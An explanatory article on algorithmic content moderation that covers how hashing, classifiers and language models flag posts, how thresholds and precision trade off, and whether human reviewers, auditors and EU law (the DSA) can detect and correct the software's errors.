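# Transparency of algorithmic content moderation and the human oversight that depends on it

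## How platforms combine automated and human moderation

Content moderation is the work of checking what people post on an online platform and removing, hiding or restricting whatever breaks the platform's rules or the law. On large platforms, software does most of this work and people review some of the results, an arrangement called hybrid moderation. The human role is mainly to catch the software's mistakes. It is shared by reviewers and appeal teams inside the company and by dispute bodies, auditors and researchers outside it. Critics have long argued that this oversight fails when nobody can inspect the automated part. Judging that argument requires knowing what the automated part consists of and where people are involved.

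Platforms used software to moderate content well before the present generation of AI, including spam filters, lists of banned words and tools that recognise known images of child abuse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, traces the wider use of AI to 2017, when Facebook described how it had begun to use it to identify and remove violent extremist content. A year later Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told US senators that 99 percent of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material the company removed was flagged by AI before any person saw it. In 2020, when the pandemic left far fewer moderators at work, platforms automated more of their moderation decisions. EFF asked at the time that the change be temporary, but it became permanent.

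### One post, from upload to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a user in Germany uploads a forty-second clip of a street after an air strike. It shows bodies and, on a wall, the flag of an armed group. Her caption, in Arabic, asks viewers to save the footage as evidence. The case is plausible. In 2019, EFF and two partner organisations examined how automated removal of extremist material affects the documentation of human rights abuses.

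The platform's software first computes a hash of the uploaded file, a short string that serves as its fingerprint, and compares it with a database of hashes of banned files. *Disclosure Rules for Algorithmic Content Moderation* (Iramina, Spencer-Smith and Yan, 2020) explains that a match lets the platform catch a re-upload without anyone looking at it. Many systems use hashes that change little when someone crops or recompresses the picture, so small edits do not defeat the check. This works well for images of child sexual abuse, since no caption could make them acceptable. It works less well for the clip of the air strike. If the armed group once used the same footage in a propaganda film, and somebody entered that film in the database, the upload will match whatever its caption says.

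If there is no match, the clip goes to a classifier, a program trained on many examples that people have labelled as violations or as harmless. The classifier scores the clip from 0 to 1 for each category of rule, for example 0.88 for graphic violence and 0.71 for terrorist propaganda. A high score means that the clip resembles the examples labelled as violations, but it does not show which features of the clip produced the score.

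A newer step uses a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, which receives the post together with the written policy and produces a verdict. This matters for the clip because a policy on graphic violence may well exempt footage that people share to document or condemn an attack. A language model can in principle apply that exemption, which a classifier trained to recognise blood cannot do. Staff can also change the model's behaviour by editing the policy text. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began testing such enforcement tools not long before March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

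People at the company choose the thresholds that determine what happens next. For example, a platform might remove anything that scores above 0.95, send anything between 0.60 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and leave the rest alone. The clip, at 0.88, would wait for a reviewer. If the upper threshold were 0.85, the system would remove the same clip within seconds of upload, under the same written rules.

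Software also sets the order in which people review content. In 2020, TikTok described a "decision engine" that ranks suspect content so that its teams see the most urgent items first. Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn write in *Inside content moderation* that algorithms usually sort the material and pass on whatever is unclear or sensitive, which leaves people with the hardest and most distressing cases. These reviewers often work for contractors in lower-wage countries. In *Content Moderation Futures*, a study based on workshops with 33 moderation professionals, Blackwell (2025) reports that reviewers typically handle hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each decision, and must memorise a complicated policy that changes often. If the screen also shows the machine's verdict, reviewers may accept it when they should question it, a tendency known as automation bias.

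If the platform removes the clip, it notifies the user. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, requires the notice to give reasons. The user can then appeal, and a person or an automated system reviews the decision. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account. The company says users can still appeal against action on a single post, but it does not promise that a person will decide those appeals.

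### Precision and recall

A system like this can fail by removing what it should have left up, or by leaving up what it should have removed. Two measures keep these failures apart. Precision is the share of removed items that did break the rules. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking items that the system removed. Suppose users upload 10,000 posts, 500 of which break the rules:

| | Broke the rules | Did not break the rules | Total |
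|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Left up | 140 | 9,460 | 9,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Precision here is 360 out of 400, or 90 percent. Recall is 360 out of 500, or 72 percent. Lowering the threshold for removal usually raises recall and reduces precision. If the system now removes 600 posts, 450 of them rightly, recall rises to 90 percent and precision drops to 75 percent. Somebody has to decide how many wrongly removed posts are worth one more caught violation. Engineering alone can't settle that question, and the answer for child abuse imagery will differ from the answer for insults.

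The same record can also look very different depending on the denominator. The 40 wrongly removed posts are 10 percent of removals but 0.4 percent of all uploads. Meta has published both kinds of figure. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrong removals below 0.1 percent of all content, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91 percent for Facebook.

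Some of the errors in the table are easier for an overseer to find than others. The 40 people who wrongly lost a post have a reason to complain, and their complaints reveal some of those errors. The 140 violations that stayed up are noticed only if another user reports them or someone checks a random sample of the 9,600 posts that the system left alone. Overseers therefore learn almost nothing about recall from appeals, even if the appeal team decides every one correctly.

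### How much software decides, and what became of the reviewers

TikTok publishes the clearest figures. Social Media Today, citing the company's August filing under the DSA, reported that TikTok removed about 104 million items in the European Union in the first half of 2026. Software made 94.1 percent of those removals, or roughly 98 million, without human review. For the second half of 2025, Social Media Today reported about 112 million removals, 93.8 percent of them automated, so the automated share in Europe is high but nearly flat.

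The change was steeper worldwide. According to figures in IT-Online, TikTok attributed 152.6 million of its 175.3 million video removals (87 percent) to automated detection in the last quarter of 2025, and 178.0 million of 184.0 million (97 percent) in the first quarter of 2026. The remaining removals, in which people presumably played a larger part, fell from 22.7 million to 6.0 million. Better software or a new way of counting could explain a drop that large, but the totals are not enough to tell which. The percentages also don't measure how much reviewing people still do, because they exclude every post that a reviewer looked at and left up.

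In January 2025 Meta significantly reduced automated detection and demotion of content, as Blackwell recounts, and presented the change as a defence of free expression. But in March 2026 it announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI wherever the new systems consistently outperformed existing methods, and would rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Meta reported that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. It gave these results as ratios, without the counts needed to calculate precision and recall. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, while the older tools covered about 80 languages.

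Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times, says that language models have already taken over half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers at Meta. For certain types of content, the company expects them to handle nine in ten by the end of 2026. In Meta's internal tests, the models made 13 percent fewer errors than people and found 10 percent more violations. Some employees object that the rollout is too fast, that the models have blocked harmless posts and that the company lacks adequate measures of performance, all of which Meta rejects. The models now do much of the reviewing as well as sorting posts for human review, so a post that the first system finds doubtful may go to a second system instead of a person.

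Meanwhile, the number of human reviewers has fallen. TikTok had 6,354 moderators covering the EU in October 2024 and reported 3,738 in its August 2026 filing, 41 percent fewer. The entire decline came before 2026, and the number rose by 64 in the first half of this year. In July, however, TikTok cut its trust and safety staff, who handle moderation and user safety, for the second year running, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reports that about 300 workers in Dublin were to lose their jobs, even after the company created 320 new posts. Hutchinson's *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* (2026) reports that closing the US office also affected moderation staff. Meta is cutting contractors first, as its contracts with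 outside firms expire.

How far AI caused these losses is disputed. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes TikTok as pivoting to "AI-first moderation" while dismissed workers fight back. TikTok did not attribute the July cuts to AI, but said it was centralising parts of its workforce in "key operating hubs". Both explanations can be true, as the Mediapart journalist Dan Israel (2026) suggests in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, which found hundreds of workers affected in Ireland and Spain as the platforms turned to AI and also moved part of the work elsewhere. A job lost in Dublin may therefore mean that the decision is now made by software or by a reviewer in another country, perhaps with less feel for the language. These changes would produce different mistakes, but an outsider who knows only the headcount cannot tell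 which has happened.

### The overseers and what they cannot see

Four groups should correct the system's errors. Frontline reviewers correct individual decisions before or shortly after they take effect. An internal appeals or quality team reverses decisions that users contest and samples completed decisions to estimate the error rate. This team is closest to the engineers, so it has the best chance of getting a threshold or policy text changed. An outside dispute body, certified under the DSA, reviews individual users' cases and can rule that the platform decided wrongly, but its rulings are not binding. Auditors and researchers look for patterns across many posts that no single user's appeal would reveal, such as a classifier repeatedly mistaking a dialect for hate speech.

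Human overseers may all face opacity, which means they cannot learn what the automated system did or why. *How the machine thinks*, a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell about spam filters, credit scoring and similar classification systems, is the standard account of where opacity comes from. Burrell distinguished opacity caused by deliberate secrecy by companies or states, by a lack of technical knowledge, and by the character of machine learning itself and the scale at which people use it.

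The clip of the air strike shows how the three kinds of opacity differ in practice. The first is secrecy. The platform does not disclose its thresholds or its list of fingerprints, partly for commercial reasons and partly because people who want to evade the rules would study them. Blackwell notes that companies also bind moderation workers with strict non-disclosure agreements. The second is a lack of expertise. If the platform gave its full log to a dispute body, a lawyer there could read that the clip scored 0.88 for graphic violence and 0.71 for terrorist propaganda without knowing whether those scores are high. Training or a technical adviser might solve this problem, but more disclosure would not. The third is complexity. The engineer who built the model, with full access to it and the log, can recompute the 0.88 exactly. She may still be unable to explain, in terms a person could weigh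 against the policy, why the clip scored 0.88 and not 0.40, because the score results from a vast number of small calculations that correspond to no stated reason. Neither disclosure nor training removes this kind of opacity.

Language models make automated moderation somewhat more transparent, because anyone with access can read the policy text given to the model, whereas a classifier's rules are implicit. How the model applies that text to a particular post is still as complex as it was with classifiers. A fair comparison with human moderation must recognize that this is also true, to some extent, of how a tired reviewer reaches a decision in seconds.

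### The argument from opacity

Two older texts shaped the present debate. In 2018, a group of civil-society organisations and academics issued the Santa Clara Principles, which asked platforms to publish how many posts and accounts they act against, notify users with reasons, and offer an appeal. A 2021 revision added requests for more information about automated tools. In *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020), Robert Gorwa, Reuben Binns and Christian Katzenbach gave the field its usual definition of the term as systems that classify what users post by matching or prediction, leading to a decision such as removal. They argued that even a well-optimised system could make moderation harder to understand and audit than it already was, complicate questions of fairness, and hide the political character of decisions about speech.

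Iramina and colleagues asked lawmakers to make disclosure mandatory, including estimated accuracy rates and a notice to users whenever software alone had removed their post. They also warned that transparency would be no "magic wand". Several such disclosures are now mandatory in Europe. For example, platforms must report the error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

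The reasoning behind these demands runs as follows.

1. To correct a moderation system, as opposed to one of its decisions, an overseer must detect an error, find its cause and change what produced it.
2. Detecting an error takes information about the post, the rule and the decision, including posts about which nobody has complained.
3. Finding the cause takes information about the post's path through the system: which component acted, on what input and at what threshold.
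4. Changing what produced the error takes information about what else the change would affect, as well as the power to make it.
5. An overseer who faces an opaque system lacks some of this information.
6. Such an overseer therefore cannot correct the system.

The argument has a strong and a weak form, depending on how "some" is read in the fifth step. In the strong form, the overseer lacks even what step 2 requires, and oversight without inspection is worthless. In the weak form, the overseer can often recognise and reverse a wrong decision but cannot find its cause, so the same mistake recurs with other users' posts.

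The claim that human oversight cannot work without transparency is hard to believe in general. A reviewer who watches a removed video, reads its caption and knows the exception for documentation can see that the removal was wrong without knowing the algorithm's score. TikTok reinstated 8.8 million videos worldwide after further review in the first quarter of 2026, nearly one for every twenty it removed. If people did even part of that reviewing, they corrected many errors, which matters to the users who got their videos back. The claim is more plausible in some cases. A dispute body cannot judge a video it never receives, and an overseer who works only from complaints will not find the violations that stayed up.

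In the last quarter of 2025, a bug at Meta more than doubled the number of wrong removals for what the company called "a very brief period". Appeal reviewers without access to the system could have restored those posts one at a time while the bug lasted, but only someone with that access could establish that the errors had a common cause and fix it.

Correcting a model does not always require explaining its errors. Engineers regularly collect cases the model got wrong, train it on the right answers and test it again. Meta already does something similar. According to heise, its language models learned in part from human reviewers' decisions in appeals. A reviewer who restores one clip may therefore change how the system treats the next one, without anyone needing to know why the first was removed. But this method covers only decisions that somebody contested, and the model also learns the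 reviewers' errors.

Meta also approves new models based more on their results than on explanations of how they work. The company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, deploys the model if it does better than current methods, and continues to measure its performance afterwards. This kind of check can work even if no one understands the model, but it requires a representative sample of decisions, including decisions to leave posts up, and a reliable set of correct answers. Meta's own teams can assemble both, but a dispute body reviewing a single contested clip has no such sample.

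## Testing whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Reviewers correct a moderation system only when they disagree with it and are right. A platform can measure how often that happens, but *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) notes that data on moderators' performance is not public. Most of what outsiders know comes from experiments and one unplanned episode in 2020.

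### What the reviewer sees

A frontline reviewer sees the post and must decide whether it breaks the rules. The screen may also show the classifier's score or the name of the rule the software matched. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes newer systems in which a language model highlights the relevant policy clauses or gives the reviewer written reasons.

If the reviewer of the air-strike clip sees only the video and the line "graphic violence, 0.88", she can agree with one click. To disagree, she has to watch to the end, read the Arabic caption and remember that the policy exempts documentation, though she has only seconds per item. Agreeing is also usually right. If 96 of every 100 flags are correct, a reviewer who confirms all of them is right 96 percent of the time but catches none of the machine's errors. The score alone also doesn't show her where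 to look for a mistake. If the screen showed that a high score for terrorist propaganda came from the flag on the wall, she could at least ask who had filmed the video.

Research on automation bias, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises, separates two kinds of mistake. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when a moderator confirms a wrong removal. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not raise, such as a threat in a video that the software flagged only for nudity.

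This tendency also appears outside moderation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which participants judged pretrial case files with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them, because participants anchored on the number. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) found that professionals in human resources and banking were just as likely to follow an AI's advice whether or not it was designed to be fair.

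### Whether explanations help

An obvious remedy is to show reviewers why the software flagged a post. Calabrese and colleagues tried this with 25 professional Snapchat moderators, who each judged 2,400 English posts, 800 on each of three screens. One screen showed only the post. Another added the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, a "generic explanation". The third showed a "structured explanation", which tagged the relevant words. In a post calling immigrants parasites, for example, the tags marked "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

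The moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on each post. Structured explanations saved them 1.34 seconds, or 7.4 percent. Generic explanations made no measurable difference, and most moderators said they looked at them only when in doubt. Neither kind changed accuracy significantly.

The accuracy result is hard to interpret because 90 percent of the posts broke the policy, so a moderator who answered "violation" every time would have scored 90 percent. Without explanations, the moderators scored between 73 and 92 percent. The 80 posts in each block of 800 that broke no rule are more informative because they represent the software's false alarms. The researchers found no significant change in accuracy on those posts either, or on posts that broke the policy but carried a deliberately wrong explanation. Good explanations therefore made experienced moderators slightly faster but left their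 ability to spot errors roughly unchanged. These explanations were also better than any model could then produce, because the researchers took them from human annotations after finding that the best available system was wrong too often.

In one of two 2023 experiments with crowdworkers, *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues), 283 people saw twelve tweets that a classifier had flagged as hateful. Only six were hateful. The researchers chose tweets on which the classifier had low confidence, the kind a platform would pass to a human reviewer. Some participants saw a saliency map, which highlights the words that most influenced the classifier. Others saw a counterfactual, a minimally edited version of the tweet that the classifier would not have flagged. Accuracy was 47.6 percent with saliency maps and 46.5 percent with counterfactuals, both below the 50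 percent expected from guessing. The researchers called the difference between the two groups significant, though the printed averages are too close for the effect size they report. They found no significant gain in accuracy over participants who saw no explanation. Saliency maps did make the work less distressing, perhaps because people could look at a few marked words without reading the whole insult.

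Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested whether a fluent explanation could mislead people. They had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, argue that a tweet was hateful or that it was not, regardless of which was true, and collected ratings from 2,400 people on 100 tweets. On a five-point scale of hatefulness, the average rating of harmless tweets rose from 3.16 to 3.64 when GPT-3 explained why they were hateful, and that of hateful tweets fell from 3.96 to 3.57 when it explained why they were not. The researchers concluded that explanations led people to misjudge about 20 percent of the tweets. However, they defined a misjudgment as a departure from the majority view of three earlier raters who had seen no explanation. Two panels of three people would disagree about some tweets anyway, so part of the 20 percent is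 probably ordinary disagreement. The shift in average ratings is stronger evidence, and it nearly vanished when people saw the arguments for both sides together.

Experiments with newer models had similar results. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, 2026) tested 450 lay users in Germany on a mock-up of Facebook's form for reporting illegal content. Some saw a single suggested legal category with a short rationale, while others saw arguments for and against several categories. Both groups saw one illegal post on which the AI was right and one on which it was wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) ran a similar fact-checking study at Google DeepMind. They gave raters the 280 sentences on which an AI checker had been least confident and varied how much of its output they could see.

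| Experiment | Help on screen | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sekwenz and colleagues | One suggestion with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| Jain and colleagues | None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |

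In the reporting experiment, showing people arguments for both sides led to slightly fewer correct answers when the AI was right (the gap of 4.7 points was not significant) and many more when it was wrong. On these figures, a single suggestion yields more correct answers overall only if the AI is right more than about 86 percent of the time. Software that handles the easy posts itself and sends people the doubtful ones will rarely be that accurate on the posts people review. In the DeepMind study, the AI was right about only 60.5 percent of its low-confidence sentences. But in the reporting experiment, choosing the right legal category did not make people more lenient. Where the AI had proposed an overly broad offence, 92 percent of those who saw both sides still chose a severe sanction, compared with 82 percent of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference may be due to chance.

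Jain and colleagues also tested a display that added the AI's reasoning and verdict to the evidence. Raters who saw it were 86 percent accurate when the AI was right but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Months later, with a more practised pool of raters, the evidence alone no longer helped, and the fullest display, which included the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy. Professional moderators resemble the practised raters more than the novices, so a platform can't assume that a display that helps novices will help its staff.

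The most encouraging result for moderation comes from Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*. They asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, and always showed them a first judgement by one group of annotators. With only that judgement, participants were right 49.8 percent of the time. Adding a stronger model's verdict left accuracy at 48.2 percent. When a language model instead pointed out cues in the conversation that the first judgement had missed, accuracy rose to 60.9 percent. That is still poor, but the cues helped participants more than the stronger model's verdict did, even though the verdict held more information about the right answer.

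Whether a display helps reviewers seems to depend on whether it makes checking easier. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer took little effort compared with doing the task alone, and other research in which explanations increased it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources made them less likely to accept wrong ones. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people using an interface for checking an AI agent's work found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. For the clip of the air strike, the date, the uploader's other posts and a translation of the caption would probably help a reviewer more than a paragraph justifying the score.

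### YouTube without most of its reviewers

Experiments test people on a few dozen posts, but the pandemic showed what happened when a large platform lost much of its human review at once. In March 2020, YouTube sent reviewers home. As it explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), it let its software "cast a wider net" rather than limit removals to what its remaining staff could check, knowing that some harmless videos would be removed too. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* relayed YouTube's own counts, which were as follows.

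| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The jump to 50 percent was not seasonal. In the last quarter of 2019, YouTube had reinstated 24,000 of 109,000 appealed videos, or 22 percent, according to Tubefilter (2020), though YouTube later revised its reinstatement data for that quarter, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. CDEI's *The use of algorithms in the content moderation process* (2021) reports a similar experience at other companies, which told a forum run by a UK government body that relying more on algorithms had led them to mislabel substantially more content as misinformation.

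The doubled reinstatement rate doesn't measure the value of human review alone, because YouTube also accepted lower accuracy when it removed the reviewers. It did so above all for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. A stricter threshold would have produced more wrong removals even with every reviewer at work. YouTube also stopped issuing strikes (penalties that count towards losing a channel) for most removals that no person had reviewed, which gave users less reason to appeal. Users appealed just under 3 percent of removals in both quarters, so nobody outside YouTube knows how many of the other 97 percent were wrong.

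YouTube's account offers a better, though vaguer, measure of what reviewers do. YouTube wrote that in a normal quarter, reviewers find that millions of videos flagged by its software break no rule. Appeal statistics omit these mistakes because the videos are never removed. Reviewers therefore catch many errors, but calculating the share they catch also requires the number of wrong flags they confirmed, and only testing them would reveal that number.

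### Seeded errors and blind review

A test of human reviewers should measure their catch rate, the share of the machine's wrong decisions that they reverse. If 40 of 1,000 removals are wrong, reviewers who catch 90 percent of the errors restore 36 posts and leave four wrongly removed, while reviewers who catch 50 percent leave 20 wrongly removed.

A platform cannot tell what share of the machine's errors reviewers catch from its override rate, the share of machine decisions they reverse. Suppose the machine removes 1,000 posts, 40 of them wrongly, and reviewers restore 40. They may have found all 40 errors, or they may have restored posts more or less at random, correcting one or two errors and putting back about 38 posts that broke the rules. A test therefore has to include posts for which somebody already knows the right answer.

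1. Policy experts build an answer key. They judge posts independently, without seeing the machine's verdict, and keep only those on which they agree. The key should contain mistakes that the software really made, from random checks as well as successful appeals, and especially near misses, which did the most damage in the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues.
2. The test team puts copies of these posts into the ordinary review queue, with the score and label that the software gave them. Reviewers know that tests take place but not which items are tests. Their answers on test items affect no real user.
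3. The team includes correct removals as well as wrong ones, since a reviewer who restored everything would otherwise look perfect. It also includes violations that the software passed as harmless, to measure errors of omission.
4. A random half of the reviewers see each post without the score or label. The difference between the two halves measures how far the machine's verdict sways them.
5. The team compares override rates across score bands, languages and kinds of content. If the software is less reliable at 0.65 than at 0.94 but reviewers override it equally seldom at both, they are probably deferring to it.

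The usual formula for estimating a proportion, *n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*ε*², gives the number of seeded errors needed, where *p* is the expected catch rate, *ε* is the margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For a catch rate near 50 percent, a margin of ten points requires about 96 seeded errors (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01), and a margin of five points requires about 384. Without seeding, the team would have to re-examine about 2,400 removals to find 96 errors if 4 percent of removals were wrong. A reviewer who handles 500 items a day, with one seeded error in every 25, would see 96 within a working week. The formula assumes that the answers are independent, so a test of a whole team needs more than 96 if a few reviewers supply most of the answers.

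A test can change how well reviewers catch errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied people sorting images of blood cells. When only 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, people missed 51.1 percent of them, far more than when such cells were common. In a field experiment, people missed fewer cancerous cells when the share among the items that gave feedback was raised to 50 percent, while the true share stayed at 20 percent. Wrong removals are also rare, so a test in which half the items are errors would make reviewers look more alert than they normally are. Deliberately adding errors to their everyday work could also help keep them alert.

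The timing of seeded errors also matters. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing an AI agent resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when it had completed one task correctly since the visible failure. The numbers are small, but they justify spacing seeded errors irregularly and withholding the results until the test is over.

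Adding reviewers does not always raise a low catch rate. If each reviewer independently catches a share *p* of errors, a majority vote of three catches *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The majority catches 97 percent of errors when each reviewer catches 90 percent, but only 35 percent when each catches 40 percent, so three reviewers can do worse than one. Epping and colleagues likewise found that in the condition where individuals missed just over half of the rare cells, majority votes of seven missed more.

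The blind comparison may also show that hiding the verdict has a price. Suppose it produces these results:

| | Verdict shown | Verdict hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals restored, out of 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Correct removals restored, out of 100 | 4 | 10 |

On the 1,000 removals with 40 errors, hiding the machine's verdict from reviewers would correct 12 more wrongful removals but put 58 more violations back online. On 1,000 doubtful removals, half of them wrong, it would correct 150 more and put 30 more violations back online. Blind review therefore suits posts that the software classifies with low confidence, but withholds useful information from reviewers on the rest. As a compromise, reviewers can record a decision before they see the machine's. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that this reduces over-reliance. It also records every case in which the verdict changed a reviewer's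 mind.

The comparison also helps to identify the cause of a low catch rate. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), detecting errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can find them, and whether the available interventions work. If reviewers miss errors only when they see the machine's verdict, the problem is automation bias. If they also miss errors without seeing it, they lack context, training or time, which an explanation of how the model works would not supply.

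Such tests require control of the review queue, which an outside auditor has only if the platform cooperates, and a stable answer key, which is hard to maintain. Meta reported that the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent because better training and workflows changed how reviewers labelled the samples. A similar change in the labels used as the answer key can change a reviewer's measured catch rate even if she makes the same decisions as before.

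Meta is increasingly replacing human reviewers with a second AI system, and a platform that does this can run the same test on that system more cheaply. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes such a test on financial summaries. The experimenter planted one wrong figure in some drafts and counted how many source lines the AI reviewer looked up before approving the drafts.

### Every complaint or a sample

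A platform that knows its reviewers' catch rate must still decide which decisions they should review. European law partly settles this. Article 20 of the DSA lets users complain to the platform about almost any moderation decision. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not "solely on the basis of automated means".

The legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that Article 20(6) does not require a person to read every complaint. Staff can supervise at a higher level, and the law's explanatory Recital 58 makes complaint-handling systems, rather than individual complaints, subject to human review. The wording also allows a stricter reading. The article applies to decisions, and when software alone rejects a complaint, the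 rejection looks like a decision by automated means, however well staff supervise the software in general. Neither reading requires staff to catch any particular share of errors.

Griffin and Stallman also think their reading makes for better moderation. They argue that requiring a person to confirm each decision adds to the workload of underpaid, hurried moderators, who will mostly rubber-stamp the decisions. They would instead have a smaller group of better-trained, better-paid experts review representative samples in detail and use what they learn to improve the system. To do this, the experts must be able to understand what triggers a flag. If the software fails to distinguish news about terrorism from recruitment propaganda, an expert who can see what triggered the flag can identify the features that separate the two. Griffin and Stallman make an exception for people who lose their accounts,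 who they think should generally be able to appeal to a human.

Evelyn Douek, a scholar of online speech, laid much of the groundwork in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), which argues that regulators mistake moderation for a series of individual rulings, when the choices that matter come earlier, in the design of rules, tools and thresholds. Griffin and Stallman quote Douek's warning that even the small fraction of decisions users appeal would overwhelm any workforce of practical size.

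Platforms can afford to have people review individual appeals over videos and accounts, but hardly over comments. YouTube received 325,000 appeals against video removals in the second quarter of 2020. At a generous ten minutes each, these would occupy about 110 full-time reviewers. But Griffin and Stallman mention a quarter in which YouTube removed 1.16 billion comments. If users appealed 3 percent of those removals, reviewing them at the same pace would take about 12,000 people. Platforms may also be able to afford more staff than they suggest. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found in a simulation that reported staffing was too small to reduce exposure to hate speech substantially, but that AI-guided human review could prevent most engagement with it for less than the maximum regulatory fine.

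Advocates of the systems view tend to overlook another reason for individual review, which is that errors are concentrated among the removals users appeal. Half of the videos that users appealed in that quarter of 2020 were restored, whereas an expert checking a random sample of removals with a 4 percent error rate would find one mistake in 25. Users who appeal can also provide information that a sample doesn't contain, such as that they filmed the air strike themselves. At the same error rate, a sample of 1,000 out of 100,000 removals would find about 40 of the 4,000 wrong ones. The other 3,960 users don't benefit unless the platform then searches for similar cases and reverses them. Sampling is still necessary to find errors that nobody complains about.

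Ben Green, the co-author of the risk-score experiment, raised an objection that applies to both approaches. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies assign to them, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty systems. Green would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. Walter (2023) likewise recommended using human overseers only where their efficacy "is proven for a given case", and an article in The Parliament Magazine argued that the law should mandate tests of human oversight. Green wrote about governments, which can decline to use an algorithm. A platform with billions of posts can't realistically do without one, so for moderation the requirement becomes measuring how often reviewers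 catch errors and changing the oversight when they catch too few.

Seeded errors can show whether a reviewer who decides complaints one at a time catches the machine's mistakes. This reviewer mainly needs to see the post, its context and the rule. An expert panel that reviews samples to improve the system also needs to know which component and threshold produced each error.

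## Explaining a removal to the person affected

What a user can dispute when she appeals a removal depends on what the platform has told her, and platforms have often told users very little. *The need for greater transparency* (Rogers, 2025) reviews research in which companies named the broad policy a post had broken, such as hate speech, but not the specific part. In one survey from before the DSA, only half of sanctioned users felt confident that they understood the sanction, and users were unsure which content had triggered it. One user learned that there were seven days to appeal but not how to do so.

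### What Article 17 requires

Under Article 17 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, a platform that restricts a user's content or account must send a statement of reasons with at least the following information:

- **The restriction:** whether the platform removed, blocked or demoted the post or took some other measure, and where relevant in which countries and for how long.
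- **The facts:** what the platform relied on, including where relevant whether somebody reported the post or the platform found it on its own initiative.
- **The use of automation:** what part software played in the decision, and whether software detected the post.
- **The ground:** the law or the clause of the platform's terms that the post broke, and why the post broke it.
- **The means of redress:** how to complain to the platform, go to an out-of-court dispute body or sue.

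The platform's statement to the user must be as precise as reasonably possible and must allow the user to make effective use of the available remedies. The duty also covers measures a user might never notice, such as showing a post to fewer people. It does not apply if the platform has no electronic contact details for the user, if the content is deceptive high-volume commercial material (roughly, spam), or if the platform is carrying out an official order against illegal content. In the United States, platforms have challenged laws of this kind as a burden on their own speech.

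As the European Commission's Executive Vice-President Virkkunen (2026) explained, the European Media Freedom Act requires very large platforms to give a news organisation in the EU their reasons and 24 hours to reply before they restrict its content under their own terms. Other users receive the reasons when the restriction begins and can object only afterwards.

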